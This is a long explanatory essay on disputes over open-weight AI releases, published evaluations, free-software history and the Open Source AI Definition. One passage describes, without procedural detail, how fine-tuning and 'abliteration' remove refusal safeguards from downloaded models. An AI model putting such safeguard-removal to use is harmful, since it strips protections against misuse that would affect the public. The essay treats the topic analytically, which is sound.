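# Disputes over open weights and published evaluations of frontier AI models

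## What can be opened in an AI model, and to whom

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving outsiders part of a model, or knowledge about it, that its developer could have kept private. Most current disputes concern frontier models: general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the highest capability of their time. Few organisations can build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers let outsiders use the finished model only through a service. Others post its core files for anyone to download, and a handful also publish the data and programs they used to make it. Companies and governments also publish test results for models that outsiders cannot download. People call all of these practices openness, though supporters of one often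 deny that another qualifies.

### The parts of a model

A language model begins as training data, mostly text. Training code processes the data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers, to make it useful and to make it refuse certain requests. The final weights are stored in files, and inference software is needed to load them onto processors and turn a user's request into an answer. A company that hosts the model adds an interface, filters and monitoring. It also tests the model, and it can publish or withhold the results, as it can any of the other components.

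Anyone who has a model's training data can search it to see what the model learned from. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Outsiders could not have searched the dataset if it had been secret. Training data are more useful with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) wrote in November 2026 that independent researchers had used its open materials to trace the origins of a model's reasoning and to find gaps in its medical knowledge. This is Ai2's account of its own releases, but such tracing does require more than the final weights.

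Training code shows how a model was trained. Someone who also has the training data can repeat the training, provided the code runs and they have enough computing power. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that published code often fails outside the company when it depends on libraries that only the company has. When Ai2 extended one training run for a mid-sized model, the extra training alone occupied 224 graphics processors for 21 days.

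Most of the argument is about the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking permission, study its inner workings, pass it on, and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They get the result of the expensive training without paying for it, but they do not get an explanation of how the model came to be as it is or the means to rebuild it from scratch.

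Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse. Other safeguards depend on the host, whose programs screen requests and answers and whose staff can ban accounts. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the host's filters and monitoring. The downloaded model still refuses some requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals, and so can "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing. CBS News (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's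 safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Customers and regulators can use it to compare claims and notice what is missing. Checking those claims requires access to the model, which published evaluation results don't provide, and usually to the test questions too.

Researchers disagree about how finely to divide these components. Nobel and colleagues count eight, including the computing hardware, the standing instructions that a host gives the model before each conversation, and the people who do the work. They argue that the terms "open" and "closed" come from ordinary software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. In their view, the terms mislead policymakers into treating openness as a single thing to permit or ban. They also fault American policy papers for considering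 little besides the weights. Özcan and colleagues also reject the simple division into open and closed, but they defend the focus on weights because a person needs them to repurpose a model.

Which parts of a model matter most depends on the question being asked. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman sorted the parts by whether they provide access to the model itself, help analyze its risks, or help replicate it. Someone worried about misuse will look first at the weights, while a scientist studying why a model behaves as it does may care more about the data.

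### Four choices in any release

Every release settles what the developer shares, with whom, when, and on what terms.

The first two choices leave many options between keeping a model secret and letting the public download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges these options on a scale. The scale starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Models offered inside an app come next, followed by models behind an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, as OpenAI's does for GPT-5. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, are further along the scale, followed by models whose makers also publish data and code, with or without limits on use.

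Developers can stage access over time, letting auditors in before release or widening access group by group. A licence usually sets the terms. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, forbid certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition sets one contested standard for which releases can be called open source. A licence is hard to enforce once the files are on someone else's computer. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited.

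Four cases show how differently the choices can fall.

| Case | What outsiders get | Who gets it | When | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model (Anthropic's Claude) | Answers, through an app or API | Customers whom the company accepts | While the company runs the service | The company's rules; it can ban accounts |
| Open-weight model (DeepSeek-R1) | Weights and inference code, without the training data | Anyone | From January 2025, with no end date | A licence, hard to enforce after download |
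| Fully open model (Ai2's Olmo 3) | Weights, data, training code and checkpoints | Anyone | From November 2025, with no end date | Free to inspect, adapt and build on |
| Published evaluation of a closed model (the UK AI Security Institute on Mythos Preview) | Findings from tests | Any reader | After testing | Free to read; no weights with which to check the findings |

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) argues for fully open models on the grounds that a finished model is a snapshot of a long process. It holds that outsiders should have the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency that went into the model. Olmo 3 is small, at 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but larger fully open releases have followed. Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) that the research institute IFM had published a family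 of models with up to 375 billion weights, together with their data and methods.

A published evaluation differs from the other kinds of openness because it releases no part of the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The report gives readers information of public importance without giving them the ability to use or alter either model.

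In the table, "anyone" means anyone with the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between parts of a model that are available and parts that people can use in practice. They estimate that, at early-2025 prices, the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest models, cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek-V3 about $256,000, not including servers. Renting costs less up front, and small models derived from the large ones run on a personal computer. Still, mainly companies, well-funded laboratories and states can make direct use of a free download of a frontier-sized model, and everyone else needs one of them to host it.

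Sources can disagree about how open a model is. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, a June 2026 paper, classes OpenAI's gpt-oss models as "partially open", a step below open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. The research group Epoch AI lists the gpt-oss models as having open weights without restrictions.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer can publish private model weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of the risk. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. The admission is more telling because Z.ai has a commercial reason to play the point down.

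Open weights are hard to withdraw because anyone who downloads them can copy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its site, which stops many casual users. Someone determined will still find a copy on another server or a private disk. The developer also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. It can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, and it can no longer see what people do with the old one.

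By giving this up, the developer provides much of what the user wants. The benefits of running a model locally, according to Solaiman and colleagues, include keeping the same version for as long as the user likes and not depending on an outside supplier. A hospital or research group that builds on a closed model has no such assurance.

A developer that does not know how dangerous a model is has a reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. This does not show how long to wait, and some research and applications will not happen in the meantime. The reason to wait is also weak if the model cannot do serious harm, because there would be little need to recall it. Private weights could still be stolen, and would then be as hard to recall as published ones, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case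 of such theft as of December 2025.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most of this would matter less if open-weight models lagged far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's newest general estimate, published on 29 May 2026, is that the best open-weight model has trailed the best closed model by four months on average since the start of 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

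These figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a lag of four months looks surprisingly short. The lag is shorter partly because of how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another.

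For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and looks for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark scores. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations, even if its own score is slightly lower. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error for Kimi and Gemini overlap widely, so the test may treat the two as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

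Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but concedes that private tests may exaggerate it when testers run open-weight models through outside hosts that degrade their performance. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own tests that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). That gap is again six months, so four months is probably the low end.

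All of these figures measure delays in test performance, not price or safeguards. A general index can also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks alone. The figures also cover open-weight models, not fully open ones. Ai2 described its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model as narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size, so it was still behind them.

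### Agreement on the word

Almost no one in this dispute opposes openness itself. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, but acknowledging that such models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign, and within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he doubted one of the letter's main claims, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Yet Mint reported in *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* (2026) that the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI broadly supported open models but warned of trade-offs.

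The parties have financial interests in the positions they take. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run downloaded models and has invested heavily in companies that make such models. Anthropic sells access to models that nobody can download. Eric Xing, the founder of IFM, told Reuters that his institute wanted to show what a "truly open" release looks like, a standard that releasing weights alone would not meet. The launch also serves the United Arab Emirates' ambition to become a centre of AI. Commercial interest may explain how much each party chooses to open. It explains less well why researchers and volunteers with nothing to sell, who agree that openness is good, divide along similar lines and reject each other's versions of it.

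## How software and hacker communities have disagreed about openness

Programmers were arguing about openness long before anyone published the weights of a language model. Since the 1980s, many have given away source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, and they have disagreed about what sharing it must include and what purpose sharing serves. Many were volunteers, so money explains only some of these disputes. Several anthropologists and sociologists joined these communities to study them. None of them studied AI models, so applying their findings to AI requires inference, except where two studies of AI from June 2026 make the comparison with software.

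### A public that maintains its own tools

In *Two Bits*, Christopher Kelty (2008) asked what holds together the people he calls "geeks". He began his fieldwork around 1997 and spent the following years among programmers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and activists in Boston, Berlin, Bangalore and Houston. He also read old mailing lists and online discussion groups, because the people he studied saved nearly everything they wrote. They shared a concern with keeping the internet open enough for them to keep meeting and building things there, though they had no employer, nation or political programme in common.

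Kelty calls such a group a "recursive public". In most theories, a public exists through talk, as people write, petition and assemble to influence those in power. A recursive public also builds, maintains and changes the things that allow it to exist, such as its software, networks, technical standards and licences. Its members argue about technology both in words and by writing programs that do what they think should be possible. The word "recursive" comes from programming, where a procedure can call itself repeatedly until it reaches a last step. A group that meets on a mailing list will care about the program that runs the list, then the operating system beneath it, then the network and the hardware. How far down the openness has to go depends on the project.

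Kelty distinguishes two things that people get from openness. Availability lets them see and obtain a work, while modifiability also lets them change it, put it to new uses and pass the result on with the same rights. He finds modifiability more unsettling because it leaves unclear when a work is finished and who decides. A published test of a closed AI model is available but gives readers nothing to modify, while open weights offer a good deal of both. People who run open-weight models at home maintain some of what they depend on, such as inference software and fine-tuned variants. But they still wait for a company to train the next model, so they are a recursive public only down to the level of the weights.

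Such a public need not be hostile to business. Two of the people Kelty followed, Sean and Adrian, had founded a medical-imaging company, Amicas, to break the hold of closed hospital systems by building on internet standards. When he met them in 1997, five employees were working in Adrian's living room. By 2003 the company had more than 200 employees, its founders were fairly rich, and by Kelty's account it sold the kind of broken software they had set out to fight. They still sincerely believed in openness and were already planning a project to give patients control of their own health records, but that belief had not determined how their company behaved once it succeeded.

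### Three views of freedom and secrecy

People who want an open infrastructure can still disagree about what may stay hidden. Coleman and Golub (2008), in *Hacker Practice*, drew on fieldwork and the history of American hacking from the 1960s to 2004, and concluded that there is no single hacker ethic. They describe three "moral genres", which are ways of speaking and acting. One person can move between several, much as a bilingual speaker changes languages.

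They call the first genre "crypto-freedom", the politics of encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let people strongly encrypt their messages on ordinary personal computers. He hurried because he had heard of a US Senate bill to ban cryptography. The FBI then investigated him for years before the government dropped the matter. From 1992 the Cypherpunks, a loose association of programmers and civil-rights advocates, carried on the work. In this genre, freedom means that governments and companies leave the individual alone. Secrecy protects that freedom, but the tools for keeping secrets should be public. One reason the Cypherpunks gave was that nobody can shut down a system that has spread widely enough.

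The free software movement has been more suspicious of secrecy than the Cypherpunks were. When administrators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made passwords compulsory, the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, then a programmer there, arranged for users who logged on with a password to see a message suggesting that they simply press the return key instead. He objected to anything that kept people from knowledge they could have learned from and shared, including copyright on software, but not to personal privacy as such. Coleman and Golub connect this view to positive liberty, the ability to develop one's capacities, here in the company of others. The Cypherpunks' view was closer to negative liberty, the absence of interference.

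Underground hackers, who break into systems, regard complete access and complete privacy as ideals that nobody reaches. They take much of their pleasure in getting through barriers that others put up, and they demonstrate freedom by breaking rules. They treat an institution's secrets as a challenge, but they need secrecy themselves for practical reasons, so they go by nicknames and admit newcomers only if an insider vouches for them. They also publish anonymous accounts of their break-ins so that others can admire the exploits.

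All three genres have recognisable descendants in the dispute over AI, though this is an inference that Coleman and Golub did not make. The argument that people should be able to run a model that no company can monitor or switch off resembles the politics of encryption, and it requires access to the weights but not the training data. A researcher in the free software tradition, who wants to learn how the model was made, will get little from the weights alone. People who strip the refusals out of models and post the results somewhat resemble the hacker underground, although many no doubt have more practical reasons. So even volunteers with no commercial interest can want different things when they ask for openness. The comparison is weaker outside the United States, where Coleman and Golub did no research, and several of the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese.

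### How Debian turns disagreement into rules

Gabriella Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2013) gives the fullest account of one community's procedures. She moved to San Francisco in the winter of 2000, went to conferences and user-group meetings, joined chat channels and interned at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation. She followed the Debian project from 2000 to 2005, though *Hackers, Liberalism, and Pleasure*, her essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, dates her main ethnographic research to 2001–03.

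Debian's volunteers assemble a free operating system from thousands of separate programs. Ian Murdock founded the project in 1993, and it grew from 120 developers in 1996 to just over a thousand when Coleman wrote about it. It became too large to rely on personal acquaintance and loose agreement, so its members began to write things down.

The first of these documents came out of a conference, where Ean Schuessler, a Debian developer, suggested to Red Hat co-founder Bob Young that the company guarantee in writing that it would always supply free software. Young answered that this would be "the kiss of death". Schuessler, who owned a business himself, was amused and a little disturbed, and he and other developers decided that Debian should make the promise. Bruce Perens, then the project's leader, wrote large parts of the document.

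In the resulting Social Contract, Debian's developers promise to keep the system entirely free software, give their improvements back to the wider community, put the interests of users and free software first, and keep all fault reports public. The last promise is hard to reconcile with keeping quiet about unfixed security flaws, a practice that has long been disputed. Under a final clause, Debian stores non-free programs that some users need in a separate area and supports their use, but does not count them as part of the system. When the contract was written, there was no good free web browser or word processor. Free equivalents appeared later, and developers repeatedly debated dropping the non-free area, but in March 2004 they voted to keep it.

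The Debian Free Software Guidelines define "free" by nine tests for a licence. Among other things, a licence must let people pass the program on, obtain its source code and distribute modified versions. It must not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a licence that prohibits commercial use or genetic research fails. Developers argue over individual licences on a legal mailing list, citing the guidelines as authority.

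Newcomers have to learn all this before joining Debian. Applicants find a sponsor, study the project's policies, prepare software to its technical standard and have at least one existing developer verify their identity in person. The process can take months. Coleman sees it as moral training as well as a technical examination, because everyone who completes it shares some knowledge of licences and the philosophy behind them. When developers later quarrel, they therefore start from the same texts, even if they interpret them differently.

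Debian's members also drafted a constitution after a failed first election, partly to prevent the authoritarian style that some of them associated with Perens. They elect a leader every year, and any developer can propose a resolution for the whole project to vote on. Voters rank the options by a version of the Condorcet method, which is designed to find the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head contest. Yet the developers dislike deciding technical questions by vote, since a majority can be wrong about them, and prefer to argue until enough people agree. When someone proposed a vote in 2004 on supporting a new type of processor, others attacked the idea on the mailing lists, and one wrote that "votes HURT Debian".

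In practice, unelected people hold a good deal of power. The "FTP masters", for instance, inspect every new package by hand for technical and licensing problems before admitting it to the archive. They hold their posts because they did the work, and the leader, who could in theory remove such people, had not done so for at least five years. Developers are both proud of this meritocracy and uneasy about it, and they constantly joke that "there is no cabal". The Technical Committee, which makes the final decision in technical disputes, kept people's trust during Coleman's fieldwork mostly because it avoided intervening.

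One developer complained that newcomers had to work out everything about a job by themselves before anyone would recognise their contribution. An FTP master replied that the information was all there, and that it was not his job to educate people too lazy to put it together. They disagreed about whether public information is enough to make a project open. The same question comes up in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, where workshop participants said that access to an AI system means little unless people also have the knowledge and support to use it.

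### The same code under two names

In 1998 programmers who shared source code disagreed over what to call it. That January Netscape, a browser company that was losing ground to Microsoft, announced that it would publish the source code of its main product. Businesses became interested, and some programmers thought that the term "free software", and Stallman's habit of accusing companies of "hoarding" code, would put them off. One was Eric Raymond, a libertarian whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* treated free software as a better way to organise software development. In February he replaced "free software" with "open source" throughout the essay and noted the change in its revision history. In April the publisher Tim O'Reilly held a "Freeware Summit", where leading developers debated the new name. He did not invite Stallman. Raymond and Perens set up the Open Source Initiative and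 wrote its Open Source Definition. Perens had already led the drafting of Debian's rules for free software.

Stallman saw sharing code as a matter of right and wrong, while Raymond wanted to show companies and investors that it produced good software cheaply. Kelty found that this difference caused furious argument at conferences and on mailing lists but changed almost nothing about how either side shared code, wrote licences or coordinated volunteers. Coleman agrees that "free software" and "open source" cover the same licences and methods and differ in moral emphasis. Kelty counts the disagreement as an advantage because people who disagreed about why they shared code still contributed to the same body of software.

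Programmers disagreed about whether a licence should require people who distribute a program to pass on the freedoms they received. Stallman's General Public License (GPL) uses copyright to require this, whether or not they have changed the program. The Berkeley licence (BSD) lets people do nearly anything with the code, including putting it into a closed product. BSD's admirers see the GPL's condition as a kind of coercion, while the GPL's admirers believe it protects the community. Both licences count as free software and as open source.

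Netscape's own licence caused more trouble because it let Netscape alone reuse outsiders' contributions in proprietary products. Netscape included the clause because it had existing contracts to honour, but Stallman and Perens both urged other projects not to copy it. Netscape then wrote a second licence for new code, which did not entirely satisfy the critics. Publishing the code also attracted fewer volunteers than expected. Jamie Zawinski, who had championed the release, resigned a year later, complaining that the code was too big and messy for outsiders to make small changes to and that Netscape had never published the source of a working browser. The project's Firefox browser gained a large following only around 2004.

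The new name also came during a stock-market boom, and many programmers feared that others would get rich from work they had given away. When VA Linux, which sold computers with free software installed, went public in December 1999, its shares rose by 700 per cent in a day. The company had let Linux contributors buy stock beforehand, which eased the grievance for some of them.

In *The Moral Field of Computing*, Jon Smajda (2011) found that these quarrels went beyond the two names. He took part in several open source communities, analysed their public blogs, forums and mailing lists, and studied disputes around Android, WordPress, Apple and the Ubuntu version of Linux. In his account, people disagree about whether they are building a common good or a product for a market, and whether it is for experts or for everyone. Ubuntu's slogan was "Linux for Human Beings", and its developers argued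 over whether making the system easier for non-programmers made it more open or less. People could similarly disagree about whether a closed chatbot that anyone can use is more open than a set of weights that few people have the hardware to run.

Participants in such arguments do not always say what kind of reason they are giving. *Moral orders in contribution cultures*, a 2018 study of an open-source hardware project, found that people justified decisions sometimes as matters of principle and sometimes as matters of design. It warns that mixing up the two makes claims that participation is good in itself less clear. The warning seems to apply to AI. Evidence can count against the design claim that outsiders find more flaws when they have the weights, but such evidence does not count against the principle that people have a right to run their own software.

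In 1998, Stallman and Raymond disagreed about why source code should be published, but each could still use the other's code. AI developers who praise openness will find it hard to set aside their differences in the same way, because they do not agree on what to publish. What they release ranges from a test report to the complete training data, and some think that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would be a mistake.

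### What hackers say and what they do

The ethnographers may have believed their subjects too readily. Bruce Byfield, in his review *Biella Coleman's "Coding Freedom"*, welcomes the book as one of the few serious studies of this culture, but thinks it mainly reports what hackers say should happen. For instance, Coleman explains that developers value merit without asking how friendship and politics might undermine it, and she discusses bias against women only in the endnotes. Byfield also suspects that she gives conferences too much weight because they are easy to observe, when developers submit fixes and report bugs far more often.

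The criticism is mostly fair, though Coleman records the resentment of people who felt shut out by the FTP masters and says that hackers "may not build perfect meritocracies". She was also close to the people she studied, and later helped organise one of Debian's annual conferences. The other studies have a related weakness, because Kelty's archives and Smajda's forums preserve what people chose to write in public. They contain little from anyone who gave up after a rude reply or never joined. These books are therefore good evidence of what the communities valued and which procedures they adopted, but weaker evidence that the procedures, rather than a few respected people, settled the disputes.

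### Four ways of settling a dispute, tried on AI

People arguing over AI might borrow four things from the software communities: a written definition, a licence, a vote and a fork.

A written definition worked for Debian because the FTP masters could keep out software that failed it, and because people who lost the argument could still put their software in the non-free area. No one has that power over AI releases. A company can publish its weights under any label it likes, so a definition mainly gives critics something to cite. Programmers also knew what source code was before they argued about sharing it, whereas people, including Debian's own developers, have disagreed about which part of an AI model corresponds to it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, reports the same division between "purists", who defend the established meaning of open source, and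 pragmatists, who ask what they can do with a model. Even a definition that everyone accepted would settle only whether a release counts as open source, and a model that met the strictest definition could still be dangerous.

A licence creates obligations, but they are hard to enforce against private misuse of a model. Stallman's licence worked well partly because breaking it usually involves distributing a program, which other people can examine, whereas someone can misuse a model at home without distributing anything. Restricting misuse by licence also conflicts with free software principles. Debian's guidelines forbid limits on the field of use, including a ban on weapons work, however good the reason for it. A developer who adds such a limit, as Meta did with Llama, can no longer call the model "free software" and can seldom enforce the limit.

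Debian can hold votes because it knows who its members are and because they do the work being voted on. The release of a frontier model affects people who belong to no project, and the company that trained the model can ignore any vote they hold. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* calls openness "a negotiated governance choice", and its participants wanted a share in decisions as well as access to components, but unlike Debian they had no agreed electorate. A vote would also be an odd way to establish whether a model can help to make a weapon. Debian's developers would probably object to such a vote, since they distrust votes even on which processors to support.

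Finally, dissenters can fork a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately. Before he worked on Netscape's browser, Zawinski led a fork of Stallman's text editor, Emacs. Because code is so easy to copy, the possibility of a fork gives people a reason to listen to one another. Open weights are just as easy to copy, and many groups can fine-tune them. But few of those groups could pay to retrain a frontier model, so people who dislike how a company trained one can adjust the model but can rarely redo the training. They also cannot easily keep up with the company's later work, and if it stops publishing weights, their version will become outdated. If the company also publishes its data and code, anyone who can pay for the processors can in principle create a real fork.

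A fork ends a dispute between programmers because each side can build what it wants and leave the other alone. Forking an AI model is expensive, and making a safer copy doesn't help someone who fears that the model will aid an attacker, since the attacker will use the original.

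## Definitions and licences for open models

Whether a model meets a definition of open AI depends on which components the developer released and what the licence lets other people do with them. A model can fail on either count. The researchers who made BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, published much about how they built it, but their licence prohibited certain uses. The French company Mistral put no such limits on its model Mixtral, but kept the training data and training code private. Volunteers who tested the best-known definition, the Open Source AI Definition, found that Mixtral failed and that BLOOM would probably pass if its makers changed the licence.

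### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in the last week of October 2024. The definition took its four freedoms from the free software movement. People must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

The Open Source Initiative's older definition, for software, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to use when modifying the program. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear idea of what that form was for an AI system. The Initiative's new definition for AI requires a developer to release the model's parameters, including the weights, and the complete code for training and running the model, including the code that filtered the data. The developer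 must also give "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

That information has to cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list the public data and the data that third parties supply, sometimes for a fee, and say where to get them. The text of the definition does not require anyone to publish the data.

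The Initiative's answers to questions are stricter than the definition. They divide training data into four classes: data that anyone may copy and reshare, data that people can inspect while it remains online, data that people can obtain from someone else, and data that nobody may share, such as medical records. Data in the first class "must be shared", according to the answers. A developer who had read only the definition could reasonably think that a link to an open dataset was enough, so the two documents might lead to different verdicts on the same release.

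The Initiative's requirements are the same for a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so "Open Source weights" must come with the training code and the data information. Most open-weight models lack these. A licence may also require people who modify a model to release their version on the same terms, as Stallman's GPL does for programs. The Initiative asks for approved "licences" for code but only approved "terms" for weights, because it is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in a set of learned numbers. If nobody can, the restrictions in a model's licence might have to rest on contract, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to one.

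The definition contains no safety conditions, and a licence that bans harmful uses doesn't meet it, because people must be free to use the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama licences therefore don't qualify. Neither do the "Responsible AI Licenses", which a group of volunteers, mostly academics, maintains to keep models out of applications such as surveillance and crime prediction. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, agrees with the Initiative on this. In April 2026 its licensing manager called the Responsible AI Licenses unethical as well as nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*.

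### DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 under two tests

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in 2024 and the Linux Foundation supports, sorts releases into three classes instead of passing or failing them as the Initiative does. For Class III, "Open Model", the lowest, a developer must release the model's architecture, its final weights and basic documentation such as a technical report and evaluation results. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code used to prepare it, checkpoints and a research paper. The components need open licences, so a model with Llama's restrictions should not qualify even for Class III.

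The two tests can be run on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and Olmo 3, a fully open one.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence allows any use | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No | Yes |
| Detailed information about training data | No | Yes, with the data |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Appears to pass |
| Model Openness Framework | Class III | Appears to meet Class I |

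DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, which grants users all four freedoms. It described its training methods but did not disclose the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports that R1 received its Class III grade in January 2025. R1 therefore qualifies as an "Open Model" under one scheme but not as open source under the other.

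The verdicts on Olmo 3 are inferences from what Ai2 published, and the Initiative does not certify individual models. When volunteers tested the definition, the models that passed were an earlier OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. None of these was near the frontier in 2024. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, and all four came from companies with commercial AI businesses.

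### The quarrel over training data

Some of the harshest critics of the definition came from the movement that the Initiative claims to represent. Kuhn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the Initiative's idea of open source now differed significantly from that of most software freedom advocates. He works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSIs Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reported that Perens, who helped found the Initiative, called the new definition "flawed". The industry analyst Stephen O'Grady thought nobody should extend the term "open source" to AI at all.

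The main complaint is that a model can qualify as open even if its developer does not publish the training data. The Free Software Foundation, as quoted by FOSS Force, maintains that a machine-learning application is not free unless all its training data are free. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the Foundation says users should be able to use the data to retrain a model from scratch, and not only train it further from where the developer stopped.

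Defenders of the definition reply that the law often forbids developers to publish their training data. According to an article on All Things Open, the European Union's copyright exceptions let developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it. Material in the public domain in one country may also be under copyright in another. The Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law protects the records.

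Some developers cannot share everything outsiders would need to rebuild a model. This is a good reason not to demand that every developer publish everything, but a weaker reason to call the result open source. A hospital's model could be useful, lawfully trained and responsibly run, and still not be free software, because outsiders could not rebuild it. Debian puts useful programs of that kind in its non-free area and has not changed its definition of free software to include them.

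The Initiative also argues that training data are not a model's source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild the working program from that code. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way, and even its developers may be unable to repeat a training run with the same result. People who modify a finished model don't necessarily use the original data. Volunteers in the drafting process judged the code for training and data processing to be more important for modifying a system than access to the data. Their judgement is evidence about what practitioners use, but it doesn't show that anyone can rebuild a large model from a description of its data.

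Which form a person prefers depends on the change they want to make. Someone who wants a model to answer in legal Dutch will fine-tune the weights and has little use for the original training text. Someone who wants to check whether the model memorised a test, or to train a version without a certain archive, needs to know exactly what data it was trained on. The Initiative expects people to do this second kind of work too, and suggests that they could retrain a model on its public data alone, or that a hospital could assemble records of the same structure from its own patients. Both seem feasible if the developer withheld only a small part of the data, but much less so if it withheld most of it or if the links in the list have stopped working, a problem the Initiative acknowledges.

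### Debian's debate of 2025

Debian's developers have to decide whether a package belongs in "main", the part of the archive that they promise to keep free. On 21 April 2025 they began discussing Mo Zhou's proposal that models released under a free licence but without the original training data or training program do not comply with the Debian Free Software Guidelines and cannot go into main. Zhou left open whether they could go into the non-free area. The proposal also praised companies that release models under permissive licences for their generosity. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), eight other developers seconded it. An appendix from Debian noted that some of the models the proposal would exclude might meet the Initiative's definition.

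On the mailing lists, one developer argued that the data are the source, because anyone who wanted to retrain a model would prefer to start with the existing dataset. Another brought up the "desert island test", an old Debian thought experiment about a castaway who has a computer but no network. The castaway could not retrain a model if that meant downloading half the internet. But the same developer thought that models differ substantially from programs that people edit as source code and then compile.

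A third developer admitted that nobody knew how to archive or supply so much data, but did not think this excused Debian from its policy of providing source. They would have kept the rule even where a model's makers had thrown the data away, because they believed source should give users more than equality with the original author. The Initiative, by contrast, wants everyone to be able to modify a system as fully as its developers can, so it need not ask for anything the developers themselves would not use.

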